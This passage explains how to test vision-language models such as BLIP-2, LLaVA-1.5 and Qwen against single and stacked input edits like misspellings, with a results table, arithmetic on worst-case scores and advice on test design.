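| Model | Clean accuracy | Average image drop plus average text drop | Average combined drop | Interaction | Questions that passed every single-edit test but failed a combined one |
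|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | +0.1 | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 26% |

On average, the effect of combined edits almost exactly equals the sum of their separate effects. Yet the Qwen models failed under at least one combination on more than a quarter of the questions where they had passed every single-edit test. Other questions must have offset these failures, for example questions that a model failed under either edit alone, which count twice in the sum.

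The figures in the last column are less alarming than they look, because each question had 400 chances to fail. The Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests on these questions. But the failures were mostly not random. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90 percent failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of comparable passes became failures.

Testing only the strongest edits missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 11 to 14 percent failed at some lower strength. Wan and Wang chose new random positions for the edits at each strength, so a weaker version could misspell a more important word.

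A report on stacked edits should therefore give, along with the accuracies, the number of answers that went from right to wrong, the number that went from wrong to right, and the number that were wrong only when both edits were applied. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, applying both edits changed 270 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, and 110 answers were wrong only with both edits.

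A worst-case score, the share of questions answered correctly in every version, suits systems where a single failure is serious. The score falls as versions are added, even if the edits have no effect. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each run has an 81 percent chance of being right four times in a row, but only a 36 percent chance of being right twenty times in a row. A fair comparison uses the same number of runs on the unedited question.

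### Single edits or stacked edits?

Stacked tests are closer to real use if users' messages contain several flaws, and they can find failures that single-edit tests miss. Single-edit tests cost less, show which change caused a drop in accuracy, and make fewer questions invalid. The better choice depends on what the result is for.

Testing edits one at a time is enough to find which flaw a model handles worst, or to check whether a new version has become more sensitive to typos. It is also enough if real messages seldom contain two flaws. It isn't enough to declare a model safe from combinations, because a model whose accuracy is near the maximum can lose almost nothing to each edit alone and much more to two edits together.

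A company that only wants to know how well its system handles real messages can skip testing single edits. It needs the clean questions and a mixture of edited ones, with each combination of edits as common as in actual use. If accuracy is too low, single-edit tests can help find the cause.

All four conditions are needed to claim that edits amplify each other, or to decide how much a spell-checker would help when other flaws remain. When there are many candidate edits, a sensible plan is to test each one alone, then test the pairs that users often produce, including pairs of edits that each lower accuracy only slightly on their own. Testing a few longer stacks can then show whether the results from pairs predict their effects well enough. Testing a pair in both orders makes five conditions, so with 3,000 questions and four repeats, one pair takes 3,000 × 5 × 4 = 60,000 answers. That is practical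 for a few important pairs, but not for all 462 ordered pairs of AutoEvoEval's edits.
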